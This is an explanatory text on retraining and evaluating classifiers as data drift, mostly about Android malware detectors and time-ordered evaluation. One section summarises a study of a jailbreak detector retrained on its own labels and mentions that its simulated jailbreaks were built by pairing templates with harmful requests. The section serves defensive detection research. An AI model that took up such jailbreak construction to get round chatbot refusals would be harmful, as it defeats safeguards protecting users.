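At step 3, an expanding window keeps every earlier month, while a sliding window drops the oldest month each time it adds a new one. The table compares the two windows in the moving-boundary example, where the dividing point rises by one percentage point a month.

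| Training | Mean error, months 19–30 |
|---|---|
| Once, on months 1–12 (holdout) | 18.0% |
| Once, on months 1–18 (merged) | 15.0% |
| Once, on months 7–18 | 12.0% |
| Monthly, expanding window | 12.25% |
| Monthly, twelve-month sliding window | 6.5% |

The sliding window gives an error of 6.5% every month. With the expanding window, the training data get older on average as the history grows, so the error rises from 9.5% in month 19 to 15.0% in month 30. Monthly retraining on the whole history is slightly worse than training once on months 7 to 18. With real data, however, the benefit of having more examples in a longer window can outweigh the harm from their age.

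If the classifier is retrained quarterly, each test period should last three months. *Wild-Time*'s Eval-Stream design, which tests each model on several later periods, suits an operator who updates the classifier less often than new data arrive.

In rolling evaluation, the evaluator still has to decide whether to train on the validation data. If the latest six months are withheld at every cut-off and never used for training, the expanding-window error averages 15.25%, three percentage points higher than with merging. The gap is the same for models trained once.

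Peleška and Šír (2026), in *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning*, use a rolling design to test neural networks on 12 prediction tasks from four databases, which cover online advertising, motor racing, a question-and-answer site and clinical trials. At each cut-off, they train a network on all earlier data and use the next stretch of data to choose which saved copy to keep. That network never trains on the stretch, which creates a lag of six days for the advertising tasks, two and a half years for the clinical trials and about five years for motor racing. In ten of the 12 tasks, networks trained up to later cut-offs did clearly better on the final periods. Those networks had both newer and more training data, so the results don't separate the effect of a shorter lag from the effect of a larger training set.

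### When the gap closes

In monthly retraining as Alam and colleagues test it, the detector learns from some newly labelled apps every month, including the validation months. Let $T$ be the training apps from months 1 to 12, $V$ all the apps from validation months 13 to 18, and $S_j$ the apps that analysts label in month $j$. When the detector faces test month $m$, its training data are

$$\text{holdout: } T \cup S_{13} \cup \dots \cup S_{m-1} \qquad\quad \text{merged: } T \cup V \cup S_{19} \cup \dots \cup S_{m-1}$$

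If analysts label every app, $S_{13}$ to $S_{18}$ together make up $V$. Both versions then have the same training data from the first test month onwards, so if their settings are also the same, their scores can differ only through random variation.

If analysts label 50 apps a month, the holdout version has been trained on 300 validation apps when testing begins. On Drebin, the merged version has been trained on all 20,137, or somewhat fewer after duplicates are removed. Analysts never label the remaining validation apps in later months, so the gap can persist for as long as the validation months are useful.

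How much the 300 labels help depends on which apps the analysts label. For five of the six methods, Alam and colleagues choose the apps the detector is least certain about. The hierarchical contrastive classifier (HCC) uses a related rule that also compares each app with similar training apps. Labels chosen in these ways are usually more informative, but the selection can work badly when the decision boundary has moved far.

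Suppose 3,000 apps arrive in month 19 of the moving-boundary example, when the merged model's cut is at 0.385 and the true dividing point is at 0.48. The 50 apps nearest the cut lie between about 0.377 and 0.393, and all are benign. Their labels show that the cut is too low but not by how much. Labeling 50 apps chosen at random would locate the dividing point to within a few hundredths.

### Monthly retraining with 50 labels

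To choose new settings for this experiment, Alam and colleagues tried 100 combinations for each method and simulated monthly updates during the validation period. They then retrained each detector every test month and tested it on the following month. They rebuilt the random forest, the support vector machine (SVM) and XGBoost from scratch each time, but continued training the existing neural networks. The table gives mean monthly F1 in percent.

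| Method | Drebin, holdout | Drebin, merged | Gain | APIGraph, holdout | APIGraph, merged | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 62.7 | 61.9 | −0.8 | 87.4 | 87.1 | −0.3 |
| SVM | 59.6 | 64.4 | 4.8 | 84.4 | 83.7 | −0.7 |
| XGBoost | 81.1 | 82.2 | 1.1 | 88.9 | 88.7 | −0.2 |
| MLP | 61.8 | 67.9 | 6.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 0.0 |
| SCC | 68.2 | 71.0 | 2.8 | 86.0 | 85.6 | −0.4 |
| HCC | 68.5 | 73.5 | 5.0 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 0.4 |

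On Drebin, the average gain from merging falls from 14.5 points for detectors trained once to 3.2 points for detectors updated monthly. With 100 labels a month, it falls to 2.1 points, and XGBoost scores 82.5 with or without merging. This fits the explanation above, since every additional label makes the two sets of training data more alike.

For most methods, the remaining gains on Drebin are too large to be random variation between training runs. The HCC's gain of 5.0 points has a standard error of about 1.5. Its merged version catches 67% of malware instead of 60%, with a slightly higher false positive rate (0.66% against 0.57%). The random forest's loss of 0.8 points could easily be chance.

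On APIGraph, every difference is below one point, and four of the six favour holdout training. The longer test may partly explain this, as it may for detectors trained once. Merging also adds 78% more old apps, which reduces the weight of the newly labelled ones. The search for settings also simulated the holdout version, starting from one year of data and adding 50 labels a month, so the chosen settings may suit that version better. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

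Regular updates raised scores far more than merging did. For XGBoost on Drebin without duplicates, holdout training gave an F1 of 47.3 when the detector was never updated and 81.1 with monthly updates, which used fewer than 1,200 extra labels over two years. Merging without updates used many more labels but reached only 59.5. Part of the difference comes from the test data in the monthly experiment. The researchers removed duplicates only within each month, so apps that had appeared in earlier months remained, and these are easier to recognise.

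Merging can still change the ranking of detectors that receive updates. XGBoost comes first in every version of the experiment, but on Drebin with 50 labels the random forest drops from fourth place under holdout training to last under merged training.

### Retraining when the data change

An operator can retrain at fixed intervals or only when the data appear to have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches with no retraining. The experiments used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families, sorted by date and divided into batches of 50. In each experiment, a classifier had to distinguish successive batches of one family from a fixed sample of another.

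Their drift detectors need no labels, which is useful when labels arrive late. One groups the apps from two neighbouring batches into clusters and measures how distinct the clusters are. It signals drift if this measure changes by more than a set amount from one pair of batches to the next. The table gives the average accuracy of a plain neural network with this detector.

| Schedule | Accuracy |
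|---|---|
| Never retrained | 82.5% |
| Retrained when the detector signals drift | 94.8% |
| Retrained on every batch | 96.7% |

Using drift signals to decide when to retrain avoided more than 58% of the retraining and lowered accuracy by about two points. But the design favours retraining in two ways. A retrained classifier learns from the first 30 apps of a batch and is tested on the other 20, so it never has to predict the next batch. The researchers also tuned each classifier on its own batch's test apps. The classifier retrained every time therefore had this advantage in every batch, while the one never retrained had it only in the first.

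Berruz Chungata and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned on test data and call the results an upper bound. They argue that the comparison is still fair because they tuned all three versions similarly, but that argument overlooks this difference. They also chose the drift detector's threshold based on the accuracy it produced on the same apps, so an operator who chooses a threshold in advance should expect a worse trade-off between accuracy and retraining.

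Regular retraining still leaves some loss in performance. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) uses Android apps from 2008 to 2020, taken from the *KronoDroid* collection. Detectors trained on all years up to a given date did better on later years than detectors trained on a single year, but worse than detectors trained and tested on random parts of the same year. Training the same-year detectors requires labelled apps from the year being tested, which an operator doesn't have at the start of that year.

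### Retraining without new labels

Human labels are expensive, so Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested in *JailbreaksOverTime* whether a jailbreak detector could learn from its own predictions. Jailbreaks are prompts that try to make a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests from February to December 2023.

The researchers trained the detector on the first month of prompts with human labels. Each week, they used the current detector to label the new prompts, then trained a new detector on all the prompts so far and tested it on the following week's prompts. For comparison, they also retrained one detector with the correct labels and left another unchanged. The table gives the share of jailbreaks detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

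| Training | Whole test period | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Weekly, with correct labels | 99.7% | not reported |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Retraining on the detector's own labels worked less well when the detector started with only one week of human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 95.6% with monthly retraining and 95.5% with retraining every two months, the same as with no retraining. With correct labels, the schedule made little difference, and the detector caught at least 99.6% on all three.

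The benign requests come from real chatbot traffic, but about 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. To make each one, the researchers drew one of 76 templates at random, weighted by votes on a website, and attached a different harmful request. The same templates recur for weeks, which probably makes the test easier than detecting attacks in real traffic.

Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label for a given prompt never changes. In the moving-boundary example, the correct label for a given app does change, so self-labelling would fail completely. A detector with its cut at 0.385 would label every new app according to that cut, and retraining on those labels would leave the cut where it was.

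Uncertain examples are often the most useful ones to send to an analyst, but they can be a poor choice for retraining without human labels, because they are the ones a detector is most likely to label wrongly. Retraining only on the half of the prompts the detector was least certain about reduced detection from 99.8% to 97.8% at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly below the unchanged detector's 98.0%.

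### Starting again or continuing from the old model

Retraining can mean fitting a new model from scratch or fine-tuning, which continues to train the old one. Peleška and Šír compared training from scratch with three kinds of fine-tuning: on all data so far, on the newest data only, and on a mixture in which half the batches come from the newest data. They conclude that fine-tuning consistently does better, but on the five tasks that involve predicting a number, the best kind of fine-tuning had a lower average error than training from scratch on three and a higher one on two.

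A limit on training length may explain some of fine-tuning's advantage. At each cut-off, a network could train for at most 2,000 updates of 128 examples each, or 256,000 examples. The task of predicting votes on posts has 2.45 million training examples, so a network trained from scratch could train on only about a tenth of them. A fine-tuned network had already trained in earlier rounds. Its error was about 8% lower on this task, but a network trained from scratch for longer might have done as well.

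The best method can also depend on how soon the next update comes. Peleška and Šír give each example in the $i$-th future period a weight proportional to

$$(1-\alpha)^{i-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, all examples count equally. With $\alpha = 0.9$, examples in the second period count a tenth as much as those in the first, which suits an operator who will soon replace the model. When predicting racing drivers' finishing positions, training from scratch had the lowest error with $\alpha = 0$ (3.11 places), but fine-tuning on the newest data had the lowest with $\alpha = 0.9$ (3.29 places, against 3.36 for training from scratch). On each of the other four tasks, the same method was best for both values of $\alpha$.

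### Do past scores predict later results?

A rolling evaluation uses past months to estimate future performance. In the moving-boundary example, rolling over months 13 to 18 with a twelve-month sliding window gives an error of 6.5%, exactly the error in months 19 to 30. With an expanding window, the estimate is 7.75% but the actual error in months 19 to 30 is 12.25%, because the window never drops old months and later models therefore learn from older data on average.

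Two studies with overlapping authors compared estimates from past data with later results. In both, the later results came from a model trained on all the data before the cut-off, as in merged training.

Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018), in *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, used about 1.4 million tweets in 13 languages, which native speakers had labelled as negative, neutral or positive. For each language, they trained a classifier on the first 10,000 tweets and tested it on the next 10,000, then trained on the first 20,000, and so on. This gave 138 later results. They then estimated each result from the training tweets alone, in six ways:

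- Ten-fold cross-validation came in three versions. One assigned tweets to the ten parts at random, and two kept each part as a block of consecutive tweets.
- Sequential validation trained on a stretch of tweets and tested on those immediately after it, at 10 or 20 positions. The training stretch was either nine times or twice as long as the test stretch.

The table shows the median error of each estimate across the languages. Alpha measures agreement with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. F1 is the average for the negative and positive classes. A positive error means the estimate was too high.

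| Estimate | Alpha | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | +0.046 | +0.030 |
| Blocked cross-validation, classes balanced across blocks | +0.009 | +0.008 |
| Blocked cross-validation, classes not balanced | +0.013 | +0.016 |
| Sequential, 9:1, 20 positions | −0.020 | −0.013 |
| Sequential, 9:1, 10 positions | −0.023 | −0.009 |
| Sequential, 2:1, 10 positions | −0.031 | −0.013 |

Sequential validation has the same bias as holdout training, probably because its models also learn from fewer and often older tweets than the final model does. Its typical error was not larger than that of blocked cross-validation by a statistically significant margin. Random cross-validation was significantly worse than blocked cross-validation.

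Individual errors could be much larger than these medians. For Portuguese, the classifier trained on 40,000 tweets had an Alpha of 0.43 on the next 10,000, but the one trained on 50,000 had only 0.18. Mozetič and colleagues report a radical topic shift in the Portuguese data. An evaluator with only the earlier tweets could not have foreseen this drop. The study also tests each classifier only on the tweets directly after its training data, so it cannot show how well the estimates hold for a model that stays in use longer.

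Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, ran a similar comparison for models that predict the next value in a series of numbers. They used 62 real series and three kinds of artificial series. For each series, they used 11 methods to estimate the model's error from the first 70% of the data, then retrained the model on all of that 70% and measured its error on the rest. On the real series, cross-validation generally underestimated the later error, while methods that always test on data newer than the training data overestimated it.

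Repeated holdout was the most accurate method on average for the real series. It trains on one stretch of data and tests on the next, at ten randomly chosen positions. The ranking depended on whether the series was stationary, meaning that its average, variability and correlations over time stay constant. For the 31 stationary series, ordinary random cross-validation ranked first and repeated holdout second. For the 31 non-stationary series, repeated holdout and a single holdout split were the best, and random cross-validation was among the worst.

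Rolling evaluation with an expanding window also overestimated the later error. When the data is divided into ten blocks, the earliest model trains on one block, a tenth of the data available to the final model, and its poor score has the same weight in the average as any other. An evaluator can reduce this bias by starting the tests only when the training history is almost as long as the deployed model's will be, but that leaves fewer test periods to average over.
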